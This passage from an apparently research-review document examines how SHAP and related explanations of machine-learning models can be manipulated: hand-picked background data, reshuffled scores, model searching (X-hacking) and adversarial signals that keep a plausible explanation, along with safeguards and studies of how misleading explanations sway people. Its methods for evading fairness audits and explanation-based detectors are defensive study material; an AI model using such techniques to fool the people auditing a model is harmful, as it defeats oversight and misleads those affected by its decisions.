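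Multiplication also discards much of what makes SHAP values interpretable. The products no longer satisfy local accuracy, and a feature that lowers the score according to both explainers gets a positive product. An attack may be able to hide a feature by reducing its value to zero in just one explainer, since the product is then zero too. In one example from the original study, the attack changed the LIME value for race from −0.42 to 0.0, so SHLIME would have given race a value of zero whatever its SHAP value.

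## Changing SHAP values without changing the model

A company that leaves its model alone can still influence a SHAP chart by choosing the background examples. In the marginal game, a SHAP value is an average of comparisons with those examples. If $\phi_i(x,z_j)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when example $z_j$ alone supplies the fill-ins, and $w_j$ is that example's share of the background, then

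$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_i(x,z_j)$$

This holds for the standard method, which averages predictions, but generally not for versions that average the fill-ins first.

Suppose a loan applicant's gender gets −0.3 against half of the background and −0.1 against the rest. With equal weights, its SHAP value is −0.20. If the company supplies a background with only 25% of its examples from the first half, the value becomes −0.15. The table adds the applicant's other features:

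| Background | Gender | Other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Second half | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Equal weights | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Weights of 25% and 75% | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Both halves have the same average score here, so changing the weights shifts attribution from gender to other features without changing the total. Someone who checks only the total or the average background score finds nothing wrong.

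The company can't use these examples to bring gender's value closer to zero than −0.1, because a weighted average can't leave the range of the comparisons. Chance alone is unlikely to produce −0.15, since about 95% of random samples of 100 examples would give a value between −0.22 and −0.18. An auditor who knew the comparisons for the whole background would therefore spot the selection, but an auditor who sees only the sample can't make that check.

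### An audit with a hand-picked background

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies a fairness audit with this weakness. A company keeps its model and most of its data private. The auditor receives the model's score for every person and a sensitive feature such as gender, and finds that one group scores lower on average. The company replies that legitimate differences explain the gap.

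That reply can be true. In the study's constructed example, an employer filling a job that involves heavy lifting hires 73% of the men and 11% of the women, although only height and muscle mass affect the decision. The auditor therefore uses SHAP to measure how much of the gap comes from the sensitive feature itself. The auditor explains cases from the disadvantaged group against a background drawn from the other group, so the average SHAP values add up to the gap in average scores.

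To protect privacy, the company gives the auditor complete records for only 200 people from each group. The auditor can run the model on any input. The company draws the explained cases at random but selects the background so that the sensitive feature looks less important.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on neural networks and tree models, using four tables of data:

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Median fall in its importance |
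|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Share of white residents | About 50% |

The results varied between attacks. On each of the last two datasets, the most successful attack reached about 90%. In one Adult Income example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative. The gap between men and women remained visible, but the chart now attributed it to other features.

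The auditor ran two statistical tests on each sample. One compared the distribution of the sample's scores with that of scores drawn at random from the whole group, and the other compared the averages. The tests wrongly flagged samples that weren't hand-picked at most 5% of the time. Laberge and colleagues report that the tests consistently failed to detect the hand-picked samples.

However, the company knew which tests the auditor would use. It tried them beforehand and kept only selections that the tests would flag less than 10% of the time. The result shows only that a company can evade these two tests, not that the selection is undetectable. Both tests also use only scores, so an auditor who knew the usual ages or occupations in the group might notice that the sample was odd.

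That check could fail too. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, had already selected misleading samples whose features also stayed close to those of the full dataset. These samples were hard to detect even with independent data from the same population. But they were selected to hide the gap in outcomes between groups, and nobody knows how far samples kept this close to the full dataset could move SHAP values.

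Cruder methods worked less well. Redrawing random samples for the same amount of time reduced the sensitive feature's importance less, as expected from the example with 100 draws. An older method invents background examples instead of selecting real ones, and the auditor's tests soon detected it on the two datasets with the most features.

The main experiments hide only one sensitive feature at a time and apply only to the marginal game. In a preliminary test on Adult Income, Laberge and colleagues tried to hide gender, marital status and family relationship together. They made two of the three much less prominent, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more prominent.

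### Giving people each other's scores

An intermediary that hosts someone else's model can interfere after the model has produced its scores. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, assume that the intermediary knows each person's protected feature, such as gender, but has no training data and can't change the model. The intermediary reassigns the same set of scores among the people in a batch so that one group gets better ones.

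They prove that Shapley values cannot be used to detect this, because SHAP averages scores and an average doesn't depend on who has which score. However, the proof treats each payoff as an average over the whole batch, so it doesn't cover explanations of one person's score. Suppose the model gives a woman 0.8 and a man 0.4, and the intermediary swaps the two scores. For linear models, Yuan and Dasgupta derive that the protected feature's SHAP value equals the new score minus the original. Gender therefore gets −0.4 for the woman and +0.4 for the man. These values average to zero, but averaging their absolute values, or averaging over women separately, reveals the swap.

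The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. When the intermediary gave men all the best scores among 1,000 German loan applicants, SHAP ranked gender first for 67% of applicants. When it reshuffled only the top 15% of scores, gender came first for fewer than 2% of applicants, though it still came second for 26%. Reshuffling only the top scores can do as much harm as the full version if only the top applicants get a loan.

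In a test with 520 diabetes records, a hypothetical auditor rejected any model in which a protected feature ranked in the top ten or had a SHAP value above 0.05. This rule caught one of the shuffling schemes. A check for large drops in group fairness caught another, and three passed both checks.

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, use many small reassignments to make an unfair model look fair. The attacker, who could control the system that reports results to an auditor, needs only the scores and each person's protected feature. On the diabetes data, the strongest setting changed the difference in positive predictions between men and women from 0.47 to −0.01. They report that gender's SHAP value on these data was effectively zero after the attacks.

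Other results are less favourable to the attacker. The same setting changed the difference in the share of true cases found from 0.09 to −0.13, which is slightly worse. With a neural network on the German credit data, five of six settings widened the difference in positive predictions. Khan and Khan show SHAP values only for the diabetes data. They describe the method as hard to notice but report no test in which an auditor tries to detect it.

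The effect of the manipulation depends on who sees the new scores. If only the auditor sees them, the audit describes predictions that nobody used. If doctors see them too, the two groups do get more equal results, but some patients get another patient's risk score.

A reassignment leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so comparing distributions can't expose it. A better check is to score a person alone and then again in a batch. Someone scored alone has nobody to swap with, so a different score in the batch is suspicious. Yuan and Dasgupta also suggest consistency checks, and note that an attacker who receives cases one at a time would have to remember earlier ones. But such checks work poorly for systems that rank people, where a score can legitimately depend on who else is in the batch.

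### Picking the model with the right explanation

An analyst can mislead readers even if every number in the report is correct. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who tries many models and reports an accurate one whose SHAP values support the desired conclusion. The name refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only those with statistically significant results.

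Sharma and colleagues used 23 tabular datasets with two classes each. On each dataset, they trained a standard random forest and noted the feature with the largest average absolute SHAP value. Automated model selection software then tried other models for an hour. They counted the models that were more accurate than the forest but for which this feature was no longer in the top three.

The search found no such model for about a third of the datasets, while for a similar share almost every more accurate model qualified. In the second group, the forest's ranking may have been the unusual one, so a chart that ranks the forest's top feature lower isn't necessarily misleading.

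A search that looked for low SHAP values as well as high accuracy was much faster. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. In a longer experiment with 92 features, every attempt over 12 hours failed for 20 of them. On a heart disease dataset, some models more accurate than the forest also reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height.

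Sharma and colleagues trace the vulnerability to redundant features. In simulations with two nearly identical features, the search could shift attribution from one to the other without reducing the model's accuracy. If all the features are independent, a model that ignores an informative one becomes less accurate.

A reviewer with the raw data can run a similar search and see where the reported SHAP value falls among those of other good models. An extreme value is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the analyst searched for it. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that any analyst has done this in practice.

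### When provider and reader want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these problems are unavoidable when the provider and the reader of an explanation have opposed interests. Engineers debugging their own model want an informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it.

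The argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single correct explanation. Someone has to choose the explainer, its settings, the exact model and the background data, and several options for each are defensible. The bank can therefore pick the combination that suits it without breaking any rule, and an outsider has no correct explanation to compare the bank's with.

In one of their examples, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions on a diabetes dataset, but their SHAP values differed even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. In a constructed example with two groups of people, using one group as the background instead of both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

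Bordt and colleagues then consider an examiner who can test the explanations. Even checking whether an explanation matches the model requires running the model on chosen inputs. They say that an examiner who can do that should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing outcomes across groups in her own data.

This is a strong objection to explanations that a company supplies about itself, but a weaker one to an examiner using SHAP herself. Comparing outcomes would reveal the gap in the lifting job but not whether the model uses gender. To find that out, the examiner could change each applicant's gender in the data and rerun the model, which is close to what SHAP does. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but think it matters that she designs and runs them herself.

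### Three safeguards

The most direct safeguard is for the auditor to choose the background data at random. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, she already has a list of everyone's scores. She could pick 200 entries at random and ask for those records, which would reveal no more personal data than letting the company choose. Running the model on each record would show whether its score matches the list. The company could still leave people off the list or invent records with matching scores.

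Data from an independent source would avoid that problem but may describe a different population from the one the company serves. The auditor also has to decide whom to compare with whom, and the two-group example shows how much that decision can matter. Even honestly chosen background data does not protect against a model altered to produce misleading SHAP values.

A second safeguard is to fix the settings before anyone sees an explanation. A written plan can specify the explainer, the output, the players, the fill-in rule and how to draw the background. It also has to cover the choice of model, or an analyst could search for a convenient one and still follow the plan. Sharma and colleagues think registered plans could help if they are detailed enough to cover the models and settings an automated search would try. But an analyst who already has the data can run the search first and register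 the plan afterwards.

The third safeguard is a mathematical proof that the company ran the promised calculation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short code that the company publishes in advance and that ties it to one set of model weights. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a customer that the prediction and the explanation both came from those weights. Neither tool reveals the weights. The company and the customer each contribute to the random numbers used in the explanation, so neither can choose a convenient sample.

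The tests used LIME instead of SHAP, on three tabular datasets. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite prediction took almost five minutes.

SHAP would probably require far more computation. The LIME explanations used 300 artificial inputs each, whereas exact SHAP values for 12 segments and 100 background examples require up to 409,600 model runs. Networks for ECGs are also much larger than the ones in this test. *ZK-Value* (2026) does not fill this gap because it proves a different kind of Shapley value, which measures how much each training example is worth.

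A proof of this kind would expose reassigned scores, because each score would have to come from the committed model and that person's own data. It would not expose X-hacking, where the calculation is correct. Yadav and colleagues also note that it can't stop a company from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. For SHAP, the proof would also have to cover the random draw of the background, because showing that the company used a particular background would not show that it had drawn it fairly.

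The table summarises how far each safeguard would help if the auditor used it alone:

| Safeguard | Hand-picked background | Reassigned scores | Convenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor draws the background | Yes | No | No |
| Settings fixed in advance | If the plan requires a verifiable random draw | No | If the plan covers model choice and comes before the search |
| Proof of computation | If it covers the draw | Yes | No |

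### Evidence for time series

The experiments on hand-picked backgrounds, reassigned scores, X-hacking and proofs of explanations all use tabular data, so neither the manipulations nor the safeguards have been tested directly on time-series classifiers.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary changes to the background. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park changed the background ten times for one test series from each of four datasets and compared the resulting charts. KernelSHAP's charts changed the most, while GroupSegment-SHAP's stayed similar on all four datasets and WindowSHAP's and TSHAP's were fairly stable. Larger players may therefore make manipulation harder, but four series are very few, and someone who chooses the background deliberately could move the attributions further than these ten ordinary changes did.

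Papadeas and colleagues used only one background series at a time to save computation. A single series has no weights to adjust, but whoever picks it still determines the whole comparison, as the different results from zero and average backgrounds showed.

X-hacking may be easier with recordings than with tables, because recordings contain a lot of redundant information. Two equally accurate ECG networks could rely on different leads, and an analyst could report the network whose SHAP values match the textbook.

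Reassigning scores doesn't depend on the type of data, so an ECG service that scores patients in batches could do it too. If the players in the SHAP calculation are only segments of the signal, the chart has no bar for sex or age, so it can't show that the service used either one to decide who received which score.

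## Altered signals that keep a plausible explanation

An attacker who can't tamper with the model, the background data or the reported scores may still be able to alter the recording. Small, well-chosen changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it, even though a person would still recognise the right class. A strange explanation might reveal such an attack. For example, if tiny changes scattered across a normal ECG make a classifier label it abnormal, the attributions may be scattered too, and a doctor could notice.

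In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector network to tell attacked images from ordinary ones, using SHAP values for neurons near the end of an image classifier rather than its input pixels. Given one image of each kind, the detector rated the attacked one as more suspicious about 97% of the time, and it did as well on attack methods absent from its training data. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) also found that clean and attacked images had different distributions of SHAP values. Dong and colleagues found that SHAP values for radio signals fell as the attack grew stronger.

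But these attackers were only trying to change the prediction. Fidel and colleagues left attacks designed to evade their detector for future work.

### Attacks on images

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted class can have very different explanations. To hide a misclassification, an attacker instead has to change the predicted class while keeping the explanation.

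In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to change a classifier's prediction while keeping its explanation similar. They used 1,000 photographs, two neural networks and four explainers, none of them SHAP. The attack changed the prediction to a randomly chosen class in at least 96% of cases. They compared the explanations before and after the attack by dividing the area highlighted in both by the area highlighted in either. For an explainer that looks for the parts of an image whose removal lowers the score, this overlap was 0.65, compared with 0.21 after an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to explanations describing only part of what the classifier does, which makes it possible to change the prediction without changing the explanation to match.

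Their attack needed full access to the classifier and the explainer. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports an attack that deceived one image explainer in a similar way without access to the model's internals.

### The attack on time-series classifiers

Bohan Wang, Zewen Liu and colleagues applied the idea to time series in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*. They attacked the explainers Integrated Gradients, TimeX and TimeX++, but not SHAP. TimeX and TimeX++ train a neural network to mark the important parts of a series.

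The main experiments used a transformer as the classifier and six datasets:

| Dataset | What it contains | Channels | Length | Reference region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | Artificial noise with one unusually steady stretch | 2 | 200 | The steady stretch |
| SeqComb-UV | Artificial noise with rising or falling stretches | 1 | 200 | Those stretches |
| SeqComb-MV | The same, spread over several channels | 4 | 200 | Those stretches |
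| ECG | Single heartbeats | 1 | 360 | The QRS complex |
| PAM | Movement sensors worn during daily activities | 17 | 600 | Top 10% of the original explanation |
| Epilepsy | Brain activity with or without a seizure | 1 | 178 | Top 10% of the original explanation |

The attacker knows everything about the classifier and the explainer, and may change each value by at most 10% of the signal's range. The attacker tries to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen wrong class while the explanation still highlights the reference region.

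Wang and colleagues measure agreement with that region by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which Baer and colleagues rescaled to get their location score. The AUPRC is 1 if every value in the region ranks above every value outside it. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of the series that the region covers, so the same AUPRC can mean different things on different datasets.

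These are the results for LowVar with TimeX++:

| Change to the signal | Changed to the chosen class | Agreement (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.4% | 0.786 |
| Ordinary attack | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, adapted | 79.5% | 0.617 |
| New joint attack | 84.8% | 0.845 |

The ordinary attack badly disturbed the explanation, which is the effect the detectors rely on. The new attack changed the prediction just as often, but the explanations of its altered signals matched the reference region better than those of signals with random noise.

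Wang and colleagues explain the difference by where each attack changes the signal. An ordinary attack slightly shifts almost every value. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the attribution outside the reference region then grows with the number of values there. The joint attack changes only a few connected stretches.

The average agreement appears to include failed attacks, since random noise, which almost never succeeded, also has an average. This makes little difference on LowVar, because the successful attacks would still average about 0.82 even if the 15.2% that failed all had perfect agreement.

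Including failed attacks in the average matters more for Epilepsy, where the joint attack made the classifier miss only about a fifth of the seizures. With TimeX++, the average agreement was 0.912, but the successful attacks alone could have averaged as little as 0.56. With TimeX, the average was 0.981, so the successful attacks averaged at least 0.90. The attack can therefore cause a missed seizure and keep a plausible explanation, at least with TimeX, but most attempts failed.

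Integrated Gradients, the closest of the three explainers to SHAP, was harder to control. The joint attack raised agreement from 0.191 to 0.545 on LowVar, but only from 0.646 to 0.713 on the movement data.

### A region that fits the old class

High agreement means that the explanation highlights the evidence for the original class. This may not look plausible next to the new prediction.

In LowVar, the steady stretch is on the first channel for two classes and on the second channel for the other two. The attacker picks one of the three wrong classes at random, so in two-thirds of cases the evidence for the new class should be on the other channel. In those cases, an explanation that still highlights the original channel contradicts the prediction, and someone who knows how the classes are defined could notice.

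In the remaining third, the old and new classes differ only in the level of the steady stretch. The attack may have made the classifier misread that level. If so, an explanation that highlights the stretch is correct even though the classification is wrong, because attributions only show which part of the signal the classifier used. Wang and colleagues report no deletion test or similar check on the attacked signals, so their results don't show how many of the explanations were false.

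The heartbeats are more worrying. Doctors diagnose left and right bundle branch block, two faults in the heart's electrical conduction, mainly from the QRS complex. If an attack swaps one diagnosis for the other, an explanation that highlights the QRS complex is plausible for either.

### Smaller gains on heart recordings

The joint attack added much less on the ECG data:

| Change to the signal | Changed to the chosen class (TimeX++) | Agreement, TimeX++ | Agreement, TimeX |
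|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.3% | 0.636 | 0.317 |
| Ordinary attack | 94.6% | 0.639 | 0.320 |
| Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, adapted | 93.5% | 0.705 | 0.396 |
| New joint attack | 95.1% | 0.713 | 0.419 |

With both TimeX and TimeX++, agreement was practically the same after random noise as after an ordinary attack, although the noise rarely changed the prediction and the attack nearly always did. The joint attack raised agreement by about 0.1 with TimeX and by less than 0.1 with TimeX++. With Integrated Gradients, an ordinary attack that concentrates on important stretches of the signal reached higher agreement (0.329) than the adapted image attack (0.276), although it ignores explanations.

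So the ECG results are weak evidence that joint attacks are especially dangerous. They also count against using explanations to detect attacks, since even an ordinary attack did not noticeably change the average AUPRC. Individual explanations may still have changed in ways that the average hides, and AUPRC only measures how well an explanation finds the QRS complex, not how much it differs from the original.

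Wang and colleagues tested that second quantity on LowVar, PAM and Epilepsy, using the full original explanation as the reference. On LowVar, the joint attack succeeded in 88.4% of cases with an agreement of 0.834, compared with 0.254 for the ordinary attack. They did not report this test for ECGs.

Such comparisons also assume that the auditor has an explanation from before the attack. An auditor with that explanation probably also has the original recording, and can find the changes by comparing the two signals. Without the original, the auditor can only judge whether the explanation looks typical for the predicted class, and the study didn't measure that.

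### Attacking without full access

Wang and colleagues also attacked a large pretrained time-series model and a convolutional network. On LowVar, with TimeX++ as the explainer, the joint attack changed more than 99% of each model's predictions. Agreement was 0.795 for the pretrained model, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary attack, and 0.584 for the convolutional network, compared with 0.184. The weakness is therefore not specific to one transformer, although the attacker had full access to each model.

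A more realistic attacker might train a substitute, attack that, and send the altered signal to the real system. The study tried this on LowVar with separately trained pairs of classifier and explainer:

| Attack prepared on | Real system uses | Changed to the chosen class | Agreement | Agreement after an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | TimeX | 66.9% | 0.361 | 0.218 |
| TimeX | TimeX++ | 67.7% | 0.422 | 0.256 |

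Two-thirds of the predictions still changed, but agreement was only about half of what the attacker got with full access. It was also well below the levels the study measured after random noise, which were 0.632 for TimeX and 0.786 for TimeX++. The transferred attack would have visibly disturbed the explanations, much as an ordinary attack does. TimeX++ is a successor to TimeX, so this was probably an easy case for transfer. The study didn't test transfer from either method to Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

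### How visible the changes would be

A limit of 10% of the range is large for an ECG. If a heartbeat runs from −0.5 to 1.0 millivolts, each value can change by up to 0.15 millivolts, or 1.5 millimetres on standard ECG paper. A shift of 0.1 millivolts after the QRS complex can be a sign of a heart attack, so a change within the limit could matter to a doctor even without a classifier.

How noticeable a change is depends on its shape. A slow drift of 0.15 millivolts can look like the effect of a patient's breathing, while rapid jumps of the same size look like interference. The joint attack changes the strength of rhythms already present in the chosen stretches, which should look more natural than changing every point separately. But Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether people could pick out the altered signals. They also report no results for smaller limits, and an attack that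 works at 10% may fail at 2%.

### What would have to hold for SHAP

SHAP's local accuracy looks like a protection at first, because the attributions for a class can't all stay the same when its score changes. The trouble is that charts usually explain whichever class the model predicts. Suppose a recording has two segments, and the background average is 0.5 for both "normal" and "abnormal". The classifier gives the original recording 0.9 for "normal" and the attacked one 0.9 for "abnormal":

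| Recording and class explained | Segment A | Segment B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "normal" | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Attacked, "abnormal" | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Attacked, "normal" | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The SHAP charts for the predicted class are identical for the original and altered signals, apart from the class label. Explaining the "normal" class for both signals shows a difference, but the sum of the changes in SHAP values only reflects the drop in the score for "normal". Integrated Gradients has the same additive property, and the joint attack still worked on it to some extent.

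The attacker also needs a way to steer the SHAP values. Wang and colleagues say their method requires gradients of the explainer and doesn't apply directly to explainers based on sampling or on hiding parts of the input. Gradient SHAP should therefore be the easiest version to attack, since it closely resembles Integrated Gradients.

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling may not be much safer. Once the coalitions and the replacement values for hidden segments are fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on partly hidden copies of the signal. If the classifier is a neural network, an attacker with full access to it can calculate how changing each value in the signal would change that sum. With twelve segments and one background series, each step of the attack takes thousands of model runs, which is slow but feasible for a small network. Sampling would reduce the number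 of runs.

Large segments might even help the attacker, who could adjust hundreds of measurements to match only 12 attributions. But the altered signal has to produce the right scores both when it is complete and when parts of it are hidden. An auditor who draws new coalitions and background examples for each explanation would also make it harder to tune an attack to one particular calculation. Only an experiment could show which of these effects is stronger.

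The closest direct test uses images. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) evaluated eight explainers, including SHAP and LIME, under small changes to the input. They searched for changes that preserved the class but altered the explanation, and for changes that altered the class but preserved the explanation. As a rule of thumb, they counted an explanation as preserved if its correlation with the original was above 0.6. Their search repeatedly mixes and mutates altered images and keeps the most successful ones, so it needs only the outputs of the classifier and the explainer, and also works on explainers without gradients.

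No single explainer was the most robust against both kinds of change. Huang and colleagues also found that small random changes rarely produce misleading explanations, so an attacker has to search for ones that do.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) included SHAP in its tests on tabular data and measured how much explanations change between similar inputs. It did not test whether an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a joint attack on SHAP explanations of a time-series classifier.

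### Defences

Defences that work against ordinary attacks can fail against attacks designed to evade them. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that smooths an image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught about 99% of their joint attacks. When they redesigned the attack to withstand smoothing, the detector caught 16.5% with one explainer and 3.4% with another, and the explanations stayed about as close to the originals as before.

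Fidel and colleagues' SHAP-based detector has not been tested this way. They say it would be difficult to attack because SHAP values are not differentiable, but the weighted-sum argument above suggests that the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. False alarms are also a problem. The detector caught most attacks at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, that setting would produce about 50 false alarms for every attack.

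Some evidence supports using several explainers. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks prepared for one type of explainer often failed to deceive another, and the transfer results on LowVar are consistent with this. However, explainers also disagree about unaltered recordings, as the ECG comparison by Arends and colleagues showed, so an alarm based on disagreement would have to allow for how much the methods normally differ. An attacker who knows all the explainers could also target them together.

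Zhang and colleagues also trained explainers on attacked inputs, which narrowed the gap between explanation and prediction. This could help TimeX, but ordinary SHAP has no trained part to improve unless a model generates the values that replace removed features.

Tests with random noise are a poor substitute for tests with deliberate attacks. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) presents a successor to TimeX++ that produces counterfactual explanations, which are altered signals that change the prediction. At a noise ratio of 50%, more than 80% of these signals still changed the prediction, and the paper concludes that the method's design prevents hidden adversarial changes. But on LowVar, random noise changed 1.4% of predictions, while a deliberate attack of the same size changed 85%.

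It may be more effective to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on how far SHAP values can move when an input changes from $x$ to $x'$. With marginal fill-ins and $n$ players,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le 2\sqrt{n}\,L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of a change and $L$ is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. A classifier with a small $L$ has stable explanations and is also hard to attack. For one that an attacker has already fooled, the limit says almost nothing. If the attack changed a score by 0.8, then $L\,\|x-x'\|$ is at least 0.8, and with 12 players the limit is at least 5.5, although no single SHAP value for a probability can exceed 1.

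In experiments on a table of wine measurements and on images of digits, Lin and colleagues found that SHAP values changed less under small input changes when they trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Huang and colleagues found that image classifiers that were harder to fool also tended to have more stable explanations.

Conditional fill-ins protect better against altered models like those of Slack and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues' limit for altered inputs is looser with them. Altering the visible part of a signal can also change which values are likely in the hidden part, which gives the attacker a second way to change the SHAP values.

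## Whether misleading explanations change people's judgements

Many ECG machines add a small square pulse at the start of a recording to show its scale. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat one hospital's pulse as a sign of a normal heart, and an attacker alters the SHAP chart so that it credits the heartbeat instead of the pulse. The attack has changed the explanation. It has also changed the doctor's trust if she considers the classifier more reliable after reading the chart, and her decision if she then sends home a patient she would otherwise have kept for tests.

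A changed chart may not affect the doctor's decision. She may never look at it, or she may find it convincing and still order the tests because the patient has chest pain. The chart can also influence her decision even if she doesn't trust it, for instance by drawing her attention to a wave she had overlooked.

The earlier studies of biased models, hand-picked backgrounds and altered heart recordings mostly measured changes in explanations, so their results don't show whether a person would have been deceived.

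### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, measured people's trust in a model they had built for US bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. First they asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to leave out race and gender.

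The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who paid no rent as risky. The model predicted 83% of the test cases correctly.

The explanations were if-then rules fitted to reproduce the model's predictions, not SHAP values. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

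| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules using race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules using none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations matched the model about equally well, so their accuracy can't explain the differences in trust. Rules that omit race can still reproduce the decisions of a model that uses it, because other facts in the records are correlated with race. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether the explanations included race and gender, although the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

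Only about ten students saw each version. The gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be. The other six students could use a tool to ask questions about the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six is a very small group, but the result suggests that a misleading explanation is much less persuasive when readers can ask their own questions.

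A SHAP chart might mislead students less than these rules did. Slack and colleagues' altered models moved race down the ranking, but a full chart would still show race with a short bar. A student who objects to any use of race might object to that too. A chart that lists only the top few features would be closer to the rules in this experiment. The students also had nothing at stake when they said they would deploy the model.

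### Written explanations for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested written explanations from a language model on 205 people. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences defending it. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had arguments for the wrong answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

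When participants based their ratings on the explanation, as they did for about 65% of ratings, they gave wrong answers an average of 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied on their own knowledge, they gave wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Over all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 higher.

The type of question also made a large difference:

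| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Participants also trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions, probably because people reject a bad argument when they can check it and otherwise judge it by how it sounds. The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattery and appeals to emotion were generally less persuasive.

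The right and wrong answers in this comparison came with different explanations, so the scores don't show how much trust the explanation added. The main analysis also treats all the ratings as independent although each person gave 40 of them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Participants never had to choose an answer themselves, so the ratings don't show who would act on an answer and who would look it up first.

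A study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 scored people's decisions when they received the same AI advice with and without an explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis lowered the accuracy of people without medical training by 14.6%, or by 21.1% when it came with a language model's explanation. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

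So written explanations can make wrong advice more harmful, at least for lay readers. A SHAP chart may be less persuasive because it contains no argument or citations.

### Clinicians given biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) scored the decisions of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

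Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

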